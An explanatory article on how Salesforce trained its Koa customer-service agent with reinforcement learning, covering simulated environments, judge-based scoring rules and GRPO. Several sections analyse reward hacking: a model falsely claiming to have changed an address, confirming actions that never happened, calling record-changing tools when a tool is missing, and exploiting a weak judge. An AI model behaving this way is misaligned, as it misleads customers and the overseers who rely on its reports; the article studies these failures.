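        instructions: ->
            | Choose the subagent that fits the request.
        actions:
            go_to_orders: @utils.transition to @subagent.orders
            go_to_refunds: @utils.transition to @subagent.refunds

subagent orders:
    actions:
        get_order:
            description: "Look up an order."
            inputs:
                order_id: string
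            outputs:
                status: string
                delivery_date: string
        update_shipping_address:
            description: "Change where an order will go."
            inputs:
                order_id: string
                new_address: string
            outputs:
                confirmed: boolean
    reasoning:
        instructions: ->
            | Look up the order first. Change the address
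            | only if the order has not shipped.
```

The first block is the router, which Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* describes as a special subagent that classifies requests and sends them on. A subagent is the part of an agent that handles one topic, with its own actions and instructions. The actions are functions, and the specification states what type of value each input and output takes, so software can reject a call that has no order number. The instructions are in ordinary English and become part of the model's prompt.

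A real shop would also check who the customer is. The order agent in Salesforce's *Agent Script Examples* has a separate topic for this, in which it emails the customer a code and checks the reply. A specification can leave such a step to the model or fix it in advance. In a similar sample, the agent sends the first code automatically, and the model has a tool to send another if the first doesn't arrive. Training Koa can improve only the choices left to the model.

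### From the specification to a finished task

Chen and colleagues describe a program that reads the specification without running the agent and extracts a workflow graph, a map of the tools and the routes between subagents. For the shop, the graph might contain the following:

| What the program extracts | In the shop example |
|---|---|
| Argument schemas | The address tool needs an order number and a new address, both as text |
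| State effects | The lookup changes nothing, while the address tool changes the order |
| Routing conditions | Delivery questions go to the orders subagent |
| Loop and ending settings | The conversation stops after a set number of turns |

The graph becomes a simulated environment with data that the tools can read and change. Here the data might include an invented order, number 1047, that has been packed but not shipped. Public tool-use domains had no Agent Script specification, so the researchers generated the workflow structure directly and then followed the same process.

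The simulation software next adds a scenario and a persona. The scenario determines what the customer needs and which workflows the conversation will involve. The persona determines how the customer reacts, when she escalates a complaint and when she accepts that the agent has solved her problem. Suppose that the customer wants to know when order 1047 will arrive and would like it sent to her office. She is in a hurry, writes very short messages and forgets to give the order number. The finished task would contain:

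- the environment to load, in this case the shop with its router
- the customer's persona
- her aims, as two numbered sub-questions: (1) When will order 1047 arrive? (2) Will it now go to the office?
- the conversation so far, which is only her opening message
- the tools available to the model

The software writes the sub-questions by a fixed procedure when it builds the task, so they are the same for every attempt. The helper model later judges whether the model resolved each one, and those judgments determine the score.

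The helper model writes the customer's replies and the tools' results during each attempt, so the task contains no finished conversation to copy, and two attempts at it can go quite differently. In one, the model being trained might choose the orders subagent, ask for the order number, look up the order, change the address and tell the customer both results. In another, it might look up the wrong order and have to recover.

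One session can also supply several tasks. Some start with the customer's opening request, and others start partway through, with the earlier dialogue already filled in from the simulation. In the shop example, a task could start just after the lookup, with the address change as the next step. This probably makes practice more efficient, because a model that keeps failing at the first step would otherwise rarely reach the later ones.

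### Three types of environment

In the simplest type of simulated conversation, a single agent can call every tool on the task's list. This lets the model practice choosing tools and asking for missing information, but not routing.

An environment with a router is closer to the shop specification. The model moves to a subagent by calling a function such as go_to_orders, and then sees only the tools for that topic. The environment also adds a message with the subagent's job and procedure. If the model tries to issue a refund from the orders subagent, it gets an error for being in the wrong place, so it has to switch subagents when the customer changes topic.

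This differs slightly from how Agentforce works. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control*, Agentforce discards the previous topic's instructions when an agent switches topics, and the customer's next message goes back to the router once the second topic is complete. In training, Chen and colleagues append a new message at each switch, which suggests that the old instructions stay in the conversation. If so, Koa was trained with more instructions in its context than it would have in the product, and some of them were out of date. The mismatch is probably minor in short conversations, but it would grow with each switch.

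The third type is a deterministic sandbox, a program in which the same actions always have the same effect. It has no simulated customer or helper model. A task might be to move a meeting to Thursday and invite a colleague. The sandbox compares the data after the model's actions with the data after a reference set of actions, and the model passes only if they match, however persuasive its reply is. The drawback is that developers must write working software for each tool, whereas the helper model can imitate a tool that has no working system behind it.

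When the model trains on several environments together, the researchers can give one of them more weight by repeating its tasks before shuffling. With 1,000 support tasks and 250 real-estate tasks, for example, using each real-estate task twice would raise their share from a fifth to a third. The researchers did not repeat the tasks they held back to check progress. They also tracked each environment separately, because good results in a large environment can hide a decline in a small one.

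### Practice with a missing tool

Most tasks give the model the tools it needs, but a working agent will sometimes lack one, perhaps because a system is down or the agent doesn't have permission to use it. The September report describes additional training for this, in which the environment removes a tool just as the simulated customer needs it.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a home buyer asks for a list of all her inspection requests. The environment has withheld the function that lists them. It still offers a function that edits a request and one that looks up a single request, which has almost the same name as the missing function. The model should tell the buyer that it can't list her requests at the moment. Before training, the base model rarely did this in such situations. It usually called a similarly named function that changed data, and occasionally it confirmed an action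 that had never happened.

The first version of these tasks removed the tool only in the middle of a conversation. The model improved in that situation but got worse when the tool was missing from the start. It recovered after the researchers added tasks that began without the tool. This suggests that even a small gap in synthetic tasks can make a model worse at a closely related job. Such gaps can also come from the specification. If the person who specified the shop's agent never considered split deliveries, tasks built from that specification are unlikely to include one.

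### The public-data stage and the in-domain stage

The first of Koa's two RL stages, the public-data stage, used four environments: Salesforce support, healthcare administration, real estate and a workplace assistant. The first three had simulated customers, and the workplace assistant was the deterministic sandbox. The stage used public resources and model-generated interactions, not real conversations that Salesforce had collected from the internet.

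The in-domain stage continued training the resulting checkpoint on tasks from what the October report calls "production Salesforce agent specifications". This most naturally means the specifications of agents that Salesforce already runs. In the September report, by contrast, Chen and colleagues say they wrote the workflows for enterprise domains themselves. A production specification should contain complications that a researcher might not think to invent, such as two tools with overlapping purposes or an exception to a refund rule. Using these specifications makes the agent's tools and procedures more realistic, but not necessarily its customers.

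The two reports use the name Koa for different stages of this work. Every Koa score in the September report's main comparison matches a score in the October report for the checkpoint that had finished only the public-data stage, including 69.41% on a public test of customer-service conversations and 66.63% on a public test of tool calls. The September report presents training from Agent Script as its main contribution, but its results cannot show whether training on production specifications works. The October report tests this and shows a modest gain in correct tool calls.

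The in-domain stage could still be valuable to Salesforce because it makes new training tasks easy to create. Each time the company builds an agent, it also writes much of what it needs to train a model for that agent's job. A competitor could copy the method but would need its own collection of working specifications.

### How the launch claims compare

Salesforce claimed to have covered more than 14 industries. Of those it named, only healthcare is among the four environments of the public-data stage. Real estate may be another of the 14, but the other two environments, Salesforce support and a workplace assistant, aren't industries in the usual sense. The in-domain stage doesn't clearly cover the missing industries either, since Chen and colleagues describe the deployed Koa as a "single-environment" checkpoint.

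The claim could still be true, because the environment determines how a conversation works and leaves the subject to the scenario. One support environment can therefore include scenarios about a hospital, a hotel chain and a factory. But UChicago Medicine is the only company in Salesforce's pilots whose industry matches a named environment. The others, which include an accounting firm, a credit union and a business-travel company, can't tell how much practice Koa had with work like theirs. Some skills Koa practised, such as asking for a missing order number, should carry over to any industry.

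At the launch briefing, Rohan Kumar said that Salesforce had gathered its CRM knowledge "in building out the CRM over the last 27 years" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*). Neither version of the technical report explains how that knowledge entered the training data. Experienced employees may have chosen the scenarios or written the workflows. The production specifications probably contain some of it too, but they can hardly be more than about two years old, because Agentforce has been generally available only since October 2024.

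Salesforce's launch description of mapped sequences of actions doesn't quite match the technical account either. In the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues describe, the model can choose its own steps as long as it resolves the customer's sub-questions. Only the sandbox compares the model's work with the outcome of a set sequence, and it has no personas. Salesforce may have meant the workflow graphs, which do map the possible steps, or examples for supervised fine-tuning.

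### Was there really no customer data?

Wheatley writes that Salesforce "used its customer data" to build the synthetic dataset, but in the same article Kumar says that the company did not use any of the customer information in its CRM platform. Wheatley's sentence also mentions Salesforce's experience of deploying CRM systems, so "customer data" is probably a mistaken reference to that experience. No other evidence suggests that Salesforce used customers' records.

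The difference matters because synthetic data can still depend on real data. A company could give a language model a thousand real support cases and ask it to write similar ones with new names. The training set would be entirely synthetic but might reproduce unusual details from the originals. The launch release does not fully exclude this method, but Kumar's statement does, because he said Salesforce had avoided customer data altogether.

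Chen and colleagues state repeatedly in the September report that they used no customer data. The October report, which adds the in-domain stage, doesn't repeat that statement, but the omission isn't evidence that Salesforce used customer records. The company seems to have kept making the claim. Infobae's *Salesforce presenta su arquitectura de cuatro capas para integrar agentes de IA* (2026), an account of a presentation to Spanish journalists on 3 November, describes Koa as trained only on synthetic scenarios.

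The production specifications make it less clear what counts as customer data. Salesforce most likely wrote them for its own agents, in which case they contain its own procedures. If any came from agents that customers had built on the platform, they might include those customers' business rules, but they would reveal nothing about individual shoppers. Outsiders can't inspect the training set to find out, because Salesforce describes it as proprietary.

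### What simulated customers and tools leave out

Avoiding customer records protects privacy, but Koa learned from conversations that may be tidier than real ones. The simulated customer is a language model following a description, and its persona stays the same throughout the conversation. Real customers misremember order numbers, change their minds and ask about two problems in one message. The simulation includes such behaviour only if the scenario or persona calls for it or the helper model happens to produce it.

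Real records are messy too. In an account of its research on simulated businesses and duplicate data, Salesforce says companies often hold several records for the same customer, with missing fields and inconsistent names. One company that used Salesforce's matching technology merged more than a million accounts in the first month. An agent using records like these might find two accounts for the shopper and have to decide which one to update. Koa would never encounter that problem in a simulated shop with one clean record for each person. Salesforce recommends adding real-world "noise" to simulated tests to narrow the gap between training and live use, although that advice concerns its CRMArena-Pro test rather than Koa.

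Imitating the tools has a further weakness because the same helper model also plays the customer and judges the result. If Koa sends an address with no house number, a real delivery system might reject it, but the helper model could reply that the change succeeded, thank Koa as the customer and then count the request as resolved. If the model misses the error in all three roles, nothing else in the conversation will expose it. The sandbox avoids this problem but was only one of the four environments in the public-data stage.

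Chen and colleagues ran the helper as a single service after finding that it could fail when split across several copies. They also used a separate judge for their own offline tests so that a fault in the helper could not distort the results. But some of the tests also use simulated people. GPT-4.1 plays the customer in the public customer-service test, so a habit that satisfies simulated customers but irritates real ones could go unnoticed in both training and testing.

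## How is a practice conversation scored, and which scoring rules failed?

The helper model that plays the customer and imitates the tools also evaluates each conversation. It is a copy of Nemotron 3 Nano whose weights stay fixed while Koa's change. Salesforce used its early experiments mainly to find a rule for turning the helper's evaluations into a score, because the obvious rules rewarded the wrong things.

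### One rollout, from the first message to the score

In the order task, the customer wants to know when order 1047 will arrive and would like it sent to her office. A successful rollout might go like this:

1. The model in training reads her opening message, moves to the orders subagent and asks for the order number.
2. The helper, as the customer, replies "1047".
3. The model calls get_order with that number. The helper, now imitating the order system, returns a status and a delivery date.
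4. The model calls update_shipping_address, and the helper returns a confirmation.
5. The model tells the customer when the parcel will arrive and that it will go to her office.
6. The helper reads the whole transcript and gives a verdict of "resolved" or "not resolved" on each numbered sub-question.

Chen and colleagues turn the verdicts into a score with a short rule:

```
coverage = sub-questions judged resolved / all sub-questions

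score = 0          if two tool calls in a row are identical
score = coverage   otherwise
```

Two calls are identical if they have the same function name and the same arguments. If the helper leaves out a verdict or writes one the software can't read, the sub-question counts as unresolved. Such a fault can therefore lower the model's score but can't raise it.

The judge's instructions also require evidence for answers that depend on data about the customer or the system. The judge may mark such an answer resolved only if a successful call to a relevant tool supports it. A general question, such as what "packed" means, needs no call. Without this requirement, the model could invent a delivery date, and the simulated customer would have no reason to doubt it.

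Here is how the rule would score four versions of the conversation:

| What the model does | Arrival date | New address | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Looks up the order, changes the address and reports both | Resolved | Resolved | 1 |
| Looks up the order and reports the date, but says it can't change the address | Resolved | Not resolved | 0.5 |
| Looks up the order and reports the date, then claims to have changed the address without making the call | Resolved | Not resolved | 0.5 |
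| Makes the same lookup twice in a row, then does everything correctly | Resolved | Resolved | 0 |

The two conversations that score 0.5 would matter very differently to a shop. In one, the customer knows she still has to sort out the address. In the other, she waits at the office for a parcel that is on its way to her home. The rule gives no credit for the false claim, but it penalises it no more than an honest failure.

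The base model had a real problem with repeated calls, which helps justify the seemingly harsh score of zero for making one. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce paper that shares several authors with the Koa report, examined logs of real interactions. At the steps flagged for study, Nemotron 3 Super had a 30% rate of repeating a call that had already given a usable result, compared with 0.61% for GPT-4.1. A repeated refund could cost the shop money, whereas a repeated lookup only wastes time.

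This crude check compares only neighbouring calls, so a model that looks up the order, changes the address and looks up the order again keeps its full score. As written, it also gives zero to a model that sensibly retries a call after a temporary error. Chen, Zhao and colleagues counted only repeats of successful calls in their own experiment on repetition.

The formula also has no term for unwanted actions. If the model answers both questions but also changes the address on another of the customer's orders, its coverage is still 1. The same mistake would fail the task in the deterministic sandbox, the Workplace Assistant, where the final data must match the reference exactly. Nvidia allows the model up to six tool-calling steps per task in that sandbox.

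### The four rules that Salesforce rejected

RL trains a model to raise its score, and the model can learn to raise it without doing the job better, which researchers call reward hacking. An appendix to the September report describes four scoring rules that Chen and colleagues tried on the 30-billion-parameter Nano model before settling on the one above. The table shows the score a model would get under each rule if it looked up the order but resolved neither sub-question.

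| Rule | How it sets the score | Lookup only, nothing resolved | Trend in training |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Binary with penalties | 1 or 0 for resolving the task, minus penalties for faults such as wordiness and redundant calls | 0 or less | Fell |
| Partial credit | 1 for a pass; for a fail, points for good procedure up to a cap | Up to 0.6, later 0.15 | Rose without better resolution |
| Additive tool bonus | A bonus for using a relevant tool, plus weighted coverage | 0.3 to 0.4 | Flat or falling, noisy |
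| Floored tool gate | 0 without a successful tool call; otherwise 0.4 plus weighted coverage | 0.4 | Flat or falling, noisy |
| Chosen rule | Coverage, or 0 after a repeated call | 0 | Rose gently |

The binary rule gives no credit for a partly completed task. If the model can't yet finish a task, its best-scoring attempt is the one with the fewest penalties, which may be the one that did the least. This could explain why the score fell, but there could be other causes.

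Partial credit was meant to help with this problem. A failed conversation could still earn points for using tools efficiently, recovering from errors, escalating properly and basing answers on evidence. But the model could earn more of these points without resolving more tasks. Suppose it resolves 40% of its tasks, scoring 1 on each, and averages 0.2 on the rest. Its overall score is 0.52. If it learns to earn 0.6 on every failure, the score rises to 0.76, even though it resolves no more tasks for customers.

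Chen and colleagues tightened the cap from 0.6 to 0.15 over several versions. In the same example, the 0.15 cap would limit the overall score to 0.49. But the tighter cap may not have removed the incentive, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task and rescales the differences between their scores. When every attempt fails, a lead of a few hundredths of a point for good procedure can still have a large effect on training.

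The additive bonus has a similar weakness, since the model earns 0.3 or 0.4 for a relevant call even if the customer gets no answer. With the floored gate, ordinary code checks whether at least one tool call succeeded. The model's replies can't affect that check, but it doesn't test whether the call supports a particular answer. In the conversation where the model looks up the order and falsely claims to have changed the address, the lookup is enough to pass the gate. If the judge accepted the claim and coverage had a weight of 0.6, the conversation would score 1. With the chosen rule it scores 0.5, provided the judge detects that the address wasn't changed.

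The chosen rule requires evidence for each answer separately and relies on a language model to check it. This seems a sensible tradeoff, because a program would struggle to decide which tool result supports which sentence. The evidence against the rejected rules is weaker than the table might suggest. Each curve in the appendix shows one run's own score, so only the trends are comparable, and one noisy run can't establish whether the additive bonus was better or worse than the floored gate. Chen and colleagues compared the rules on the smaller model and do not appear to have repeated the comparison on the larger one.

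### Why the same rule worked on one model and not the other

With the chosen rule, the 120-billion-parameter model's score rose steadily during training to about 0.65. The 30-billion-parameter model's score peaked at about 0.47 near step 30, then fell to 0.33. Chen and colleagues conclude that even a good scoring rule isn't enough for a small model.

This is hard to reconcile with the same appendix's statement that the chosen rule "stays stable" on the small model. The two statements may describe different runs, or one run may have stopped before the collapse. Either way, the small model was useful for ruling out bad scoring rules, but it did not reliably show how long training could safely continue.

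The collapse probably wasn't reward hacking, because the score fell, and a model that had learned to fool its judge would score higher. The large model's steadily rising score doesn't prove that its service improved, since the model could also have become better at disguising its failures.

### Scoring a turn when the right tool is missing

Coverage is a poor measure when the model can't do what the customer asks. If the address tool is unavailable, an honest refusal and a false confirmation both leave the sub-question unresolved, so comparing the two would give GRPO no training signal.

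Chen and colleagues describe a separate way to train on these "constrained decision turns", where the agent must talk to the customer before continuing. This can happen because a function is unavailable, a detail is missing, or the agent needs someone else's permission. The model practises one reply at a time instead of a whole conversation.

In the example of the home buyer's inspection requests, the missing function is get_my_inspection_requests. The score has two parts, which the software multiplies together. The first is a gate:

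- If the model calls a function that changes records, such as edit_inspection_request, the gate is 0 and so is the whole score.
- If it looks up a single request, the gate is 1. The lookup can't answer the question, but it does no harm.
- If it tells the buyer that it can't list her requests at the moment, the gate is also 1.

The environment then adds the missing function and sends a message that more functions are available. In this recovery turn, the model should call get_my_inspection_requests. The software scores the call from 0 to 1 by comparing its function name and arguments with the correct call. A model that refuses politely but then fails to make the call therefore scores 0. Training adjusts the weights only for the reply made while the function was missing, and uses the recovery turn only to score that reply.

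A false confirmation passes this rule's gate because it contains no tool call. It lowers the model's score only if it makes the correct call less likely in the next turn. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, who use the same kind of gate, add that their version relies on function names to decide which functions change records. A harmful function with a harmless name could therefore get through.

### How much single-turn training helps

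The method builds on PivotRL, the Nvidia technique that trains a model on selected turns of recorded conversations. Selection matters because a turn gives no training signal when the model's attempts at it all succeed or all fail. *PivotRL* (2026) reports that this happened with 71% of randomly chosen turns in tests on customer service and software engineering.

PivotRL raised the score of Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a public customer-service test from 44.35% to 63.81%. SFT on the same data reached 58.44%. Rewarding only exact copies of the recorded action, without selecting turns, produced a score of 57.34%, slightly worse than SFT. On software engineering, PivotRL matched RL on whole conversations while using about a quarter as many turns, but SFT scored higher than PivotRL (37.40% against 32.67%).

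These results support training on single turns, but they don't cover missing tools. Salesforce also changed the method. Its environment creates the difficult turn by removing a tool, instead of finding a difficult turn in a recording.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested that version on Nemotron 3 Super, the model that became Koa. They used the missing-function tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool calls:

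| Practice tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Home buying | 40.8% | 45.2% | 4.4 |
| Hospital ward | 42.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 |

The hospital-ward result is the better evidence because the researchers designed that task independently. The home-buying task is a renamed version of BFCL's own tasks, with the same tools and order of turns, so the model was partly practising for the benchmark. A gain of five points is about 10 more tasks out of 200, and Nemotron's scores can vary by three to five points between otherwise identical runs when the server handles many requests at once. But the hospital-ward gain was the same whether the server handled one request at a time or 16, so it is probably real.

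Single-turn training also takes less compute. In the Nemotron experiments, one update from whole conversations took 16 to 30 times as much compute as one from selected turns.

A harder problem is choosing which turn to train. In one experiment on Google's Gemma 4, the model correctly declined to act in every surviving attempt at a task, yet some attempts scored 1 and others 0 because the model made the right call in the recovery turn only some of the time. Training on the refusals would have meant learning from score differences that the refusals didn't cause.

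To choose which turn to train, Chen, Zhao and colleagues hold each action at a turn fixed and replay the rest of the conversation several times. A turn is worth training if the average score differs between actions. For Gemma, the method selected the recovery turn on missing-function tasks. Training that turn raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, while training the earlier decision turn lowered it to 9.5%. For Nemotron, they trained the decision turn, as the Koa report describes. They present this as an application of the method, not a controlled test, so it isn't clear that the decision turn was the better choice.

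Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a gap in the first practice tasks had made the model worse at coping with tools that were missing from the start. Filling the gap had seemed to fix the problem, but a comparison with adding the same number of other tasks did not support that explanation. The improvement may have come simply from more practice.

In one Nemotron run, the practice score kept rising until step 35, from 60.2% to 71.8%, but the best BFCL result came at step 15. Each BFCL figure comes from a single evaluation, so the exact peak is uncertain. Still, the different peaks are a good reason to choose a checkpoint by testing it on something other than the practice tasks.

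### Did Salesforce use this training for Koa?

Neither version of the Koa report says that the deployed checkpoint had this training. Both describe it in an appendix as "complementary" to training on whole conversations. The October report lists four environments for the public-data stage, and the home-buying environment isn't one of them. The similar-sounding real-estate environment uses the coverage rule.

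There is some indirect evidence that Salesforce used it for the September checkpoint. That model scored 54% on BFCL's missing-function tasks, 11.5 points above the base model, but gained only 2.5 to 4 points in the other three multi-turn categories. Missing-function tasks are the one category this training targets, so the larger gain there would be a surprising coincidence if Salesforce hadn't used it. One of the Nemotron runs by Chen, Zhao and colleagues also reached almost the same score, 54.5%. Still, ordinary RL could have produced the uneven gains, and the deployed model went through another stage of training afterwards.

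### How far can one small model be trusted in three roles?

To train Nano for chat, Nvidia used what *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes as a large and accurate reward model, whereas Salesforce used Nano to judge a model with almost four times as many weights. A small helper saves compute, because it has to write a reply for every customer message and tool call in every rollout.

Occasional random mistakes by the judge would mostly slow training, but consistent ones are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them. For example, if the judge tends to treat confident statements as true, attempts that contain them will score higher, and training will produce more such statements.

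*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems. The judges were frozen language models that were not given the correct answers. When a judge with 3 billion weights scored a model with half a billion, the share of test answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-weight judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where it had started.

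Wang found that better judges were harder to fool, but found no evidence that a judge was easier to fool just because it was smaller than the model being trained. Only one pairing tested this, and its judge was about as good at the problems as that model. The study also used far smaller models than Koa. Koa's judge has an easier job in one respect, because it can check an answer against the tool results in the transcript. But the helper also wrote those results, so checking against them is weaker than checking against a real order system.

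The model that plays the customer can also fail. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the user. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken its own instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average.

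For Koa, this would mean some conversations give less practice than they appear to. For example, if the customer includes the order number in her first message, the model can earn full marks without learning to ask for it. Jain and Sandhu did not test Nano, but three open models of roughly its size followed all their instructions in 61%, 76% and 85% of conversations, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a model plays a customer.

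Simulated customers differ from real people even when they follow instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave more positive feedback and were too cooperative, which made agents look more successful than they were with real users. In a separate user study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The simulated users were least realistic as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Koa's practice may therefore have prepared it better for some customers than for others.

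The offline evaluation of tool calls offers some protection because it does not use the helper. If training had taught Koa to make bad calls that the helper accepted, this evaluation should expose them. Software checks each call's function name, its arguments and the call as a whole. A separate language model decides whether differently worded arguments, such as "5th Ave" and "Fifth Avenue", mean the same thing.

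A test that scores only tool calls, and not the rest of the conversation, would be less likely to expose bad habits in what Koa tells customers. Because it comes after training, it also can't correct the scores that Koa learned from. Salesforce does not appear to have published how often the helper's verdicts agree with those of people who read the same transcripts. Even a few hundred hand-marked transcripts would give a useful estimate of how often Koa was rewarded for a problem it hadn't solved.

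## How do the scores change the model, and was imitation used too?

GRPO compares the scores of several attempts at the same task, because whether a score is good depends on how hard the task is for the model. Resolving half of a customer's questions is good on a task the model usually fails and poor on one it usually completes. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that scored better than the others and less likely to repeat those that scored worse.

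### How GRPO compares attempts at one task

The attempts at one task form a group. They start from the same opening but diverge, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and the helper model's replies vary. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts, Chen and colleagues calculate:

```
b_i = average of the other G − 1 scores
s_i = standard deviation of the other G − 1 scores
A_i = (R_i − b_i) / (s_i + ε), limited to the range −c to c
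```

R_i is the rollout's score, b_i is the baseline it must exceed, and s_i measures how widely the other scores vary. The tiny number ε prevents division by a value close to zero, and the fixed limit c stops one unusual rollout from dominating. A_i is the rollout's advantage. Training makes the model's choices in that rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

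Suppose that a group consists of the four versions of the order conversation that the scoring rule graded 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0:

| What the model does | Score | Average of the others | Standard deviation of the others | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completes both requests | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | +2.83 |
| Gives the date and admits it can't change the address | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Gives the date and falsely claims to have changed the address | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
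| Repeats a lookup, then completes both requests | 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | −2.83 |

These figures ignore ε and c and use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of scores, here three. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.utils* (2025) uses the same convention, but Chen and colleagues write only "std" and don't say which version of Nvidia's software they ran. The other common convention divides by one fewer and would give advantages of 2.31 and −2.31.

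The false claim gets an advantage of zero, so training on this group doesn't discourage it. If the other three rollouts had scored lower, at 0.5, 0 and 0, the false claim would have an advantage of +1.41, and training would make it more likely.

GRPO is crude because it applies a single advantage to everything the model wrote in a rollout. In the last rollout, training therefore discourages the correct address change along with the repeated lookup. The first rollout contains a similar address change with the opposite advantage, so the two effects largely cancel. The repeated lookup appears only in the last rollout, so training still discourages it. GRPO depends on many comparisons like this to separate good steps from bad ones. Luck also affects the scores, for instance when the simulated customer gives her order number in one rollout but not in another.

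Dividing by the standard deviation means that small differences in score can matter as much as large ones. Scores of 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0 would produce the same advantages as the scores in the table.

The formula needs another rule when the other scores are all equal, as they are for the one success in a group that scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. Chen and colleagues leave such cases "unsharpened", which probably means that the software skips the division. The success would then have an advantage of 1, well below the 2.83 in the order example, although the model arguably has more to learn from succeeding where every other attempt failed.

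If all the rollouts in a group have the same score, the software discards the group and generates more until it has a full batch. This concentrates training on tasks the model completes only some of the time, but the discarded rollouts still use computing time.

How much is wasted depends on the group size, which Chen and colleagues describe only as "small". Suppose the model has a 10% chance of passing a sandbox task, where the score is always 0 or 1. About 66% of groups of four would have identical scores, compared with about 19% of groups of 16, the size Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Super. Nvidia's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo* lists the group size and the advantage limits among the software's ordinary settings, so Salesforce could easily publish them.

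Standard GRPO uses the average and standard deviation of the whole group, including the rollout being scored. Leaving that rollout out comes from a related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. According to SWIFT's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, a guide to another training toolkit, this gives an unbiased baseline because a rollout's own score no longer affects the average it is compared with. In the order example, standard GRPO would give the best and worst rollouts advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, half as large as Koa's.

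### From advantages to new weights

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. With slightly simplified notation, the loss for Koa is:

```
L = −(1/B) · Σ_i (1/n_i) · Σ_t w_it · A_i · log p_it

w_it = min(m, p_train / p_gen)
```

- B is the number of rollouts in the batch, and n_i is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout i.
- Σ_i adds up the results for all the rollouts, and Σ_t does the same for the tokens within one rollout.
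- p_it is the probability that the model gives to token t of rollout i, given the text before it.
- A_i is the rollout's advantage.
- w_it corrects for a mismatch between two calculations of the token's probability, p_train and p_gen, and m is the most it can be.

In the successful rollout, the model might have given the first token of update_shipping_address a probability of 20%. With an advantage of 2.83 and no correction, that token would contribute 4.55 to the sum before averaging. Raising its probability to 25% would lower the contribution to 3.92, so training pushes the probability up. With an advantage of −2.83, the signs reverse and training pushes the probability down. The sum excludes the customer's messages and the tool results because Koa did not write them.

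The loss averages over the tokens within each rollout, then across rollouts. Chen and colleagues chose this order to keep long failed conversations from dominating the update. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* illustrates the effect with responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens. If every token counted equally, the long response would account for about 99% of the update. Averaging within each response first gives the two equal influence.

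The drawback is that each token in a long failed rollout is penalized less. If two failed rollouts have the same advantage, the penalty per token in one of 5,000 tokens is a tenth of that in one of 500. Training therefore does little to keep failures short. The software also leaves out any rollout that exceeds the length limit, so training doesn't directly discourage conversations that run past it.

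### One update for each batch

The software uses each batch of rollouts for one update, then discards it and generates new ones with the changed model. Many RL methods use each batch for several updates because rollouts take a lot of compute, but by the second update the rollouts come from an older version of the model. Standard GRPO accounts for this by dividing each token's new probability by its old one and clipping the ratio, which limits how much the model can change. Koa learns only from fresh rollouts, so Chen and colleagues fix the ratio at one and the clipping has no effect.

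Nvidia's guide lists the remaining formula under REINFORCE and RLOO, a simpler family of methods. Salesforce therefore uses the term GRPO a little loosely, although Koa does keep the comparison within a group that gives GRPO its name.

Koa's training also omits the KL penalty, a common safeguard that increases the loss as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from. Without it, nothing in the formula keeps Koa close to Nemotron 3 Super. Koa can therefore learn new behaviour more freely, but it can also lose abilities that its practice tasks don't use.

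### Correcting mismatched probabilities and malformed calls

Even with fresh rollouts, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. They use the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, and small rounding differences build up over 88 layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can change which experts the router selects.

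The correction weight w_it compensates for this. If the generating software gave a token a probability of 20% and the training software gives it 22%, the token counts 1.1 times as much. If the probabilities are 0.1% and 1%, the ratio is 10, and the cap m keeps the token from having too large an effect. The software excludes a rollout if the two sets of probabilities differ too much. Chen and colleagues do not give the value of m.

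A separate rule penalizes malformed tool calls and reasoning. For example, if Koa writes a call to get_order but leaves out the closing bracket, the shop's software can't read it. Training then sets the advantage of every token in that message to −1, whatever the rollout's score. The rest of the rollout keeps its normal advantage, so Koa can learn from a successful conversation without also learning to write the broken call.

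As Chen and colleagues describe it, the penalty changes a broken message's advantage to −1, so in a rollout with an advantage of −2.83, it discourages the message less than no penalty would. The rule helps most in good rollouts, where the broken call would otherwise get a positive advantage.

### What hardware did the training need?

Salesforce used five machines, or nodes, for Koa's RL runs. Four held the model being trained, and their 32 Nvidia B200 chips alternated between generating rollouts and updating the weights. The fifth node's eight chips ran the frozen helper model. In BF16, the 16-bit format used for training, the model's weights alone take about 241 gigabytes, too much for one B200. Training needs several times that much memory because it also stores the adjustments for each weight.

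The total compute is hard to judge because Salesforce does not appear to have published how long the runs took, how many rollouts they used or what they cost. The deployed checkpoint comes from step 100, but the compute also depends on the number of rollouts per step. With Nvidia's settings of 256 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, 100 steps would take about 410,000 rollouts. With 32 tasks and four attempts, they would take 12,800. Neither figure includes the discarded groups.

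The final training was probably cheap by industry standards. Running 40 chips for a week takes 6,720 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $34,000 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. A month would cost less than $150,000. The staff, the failed scoring rules and the experiments on the smaller model probably cost far more.

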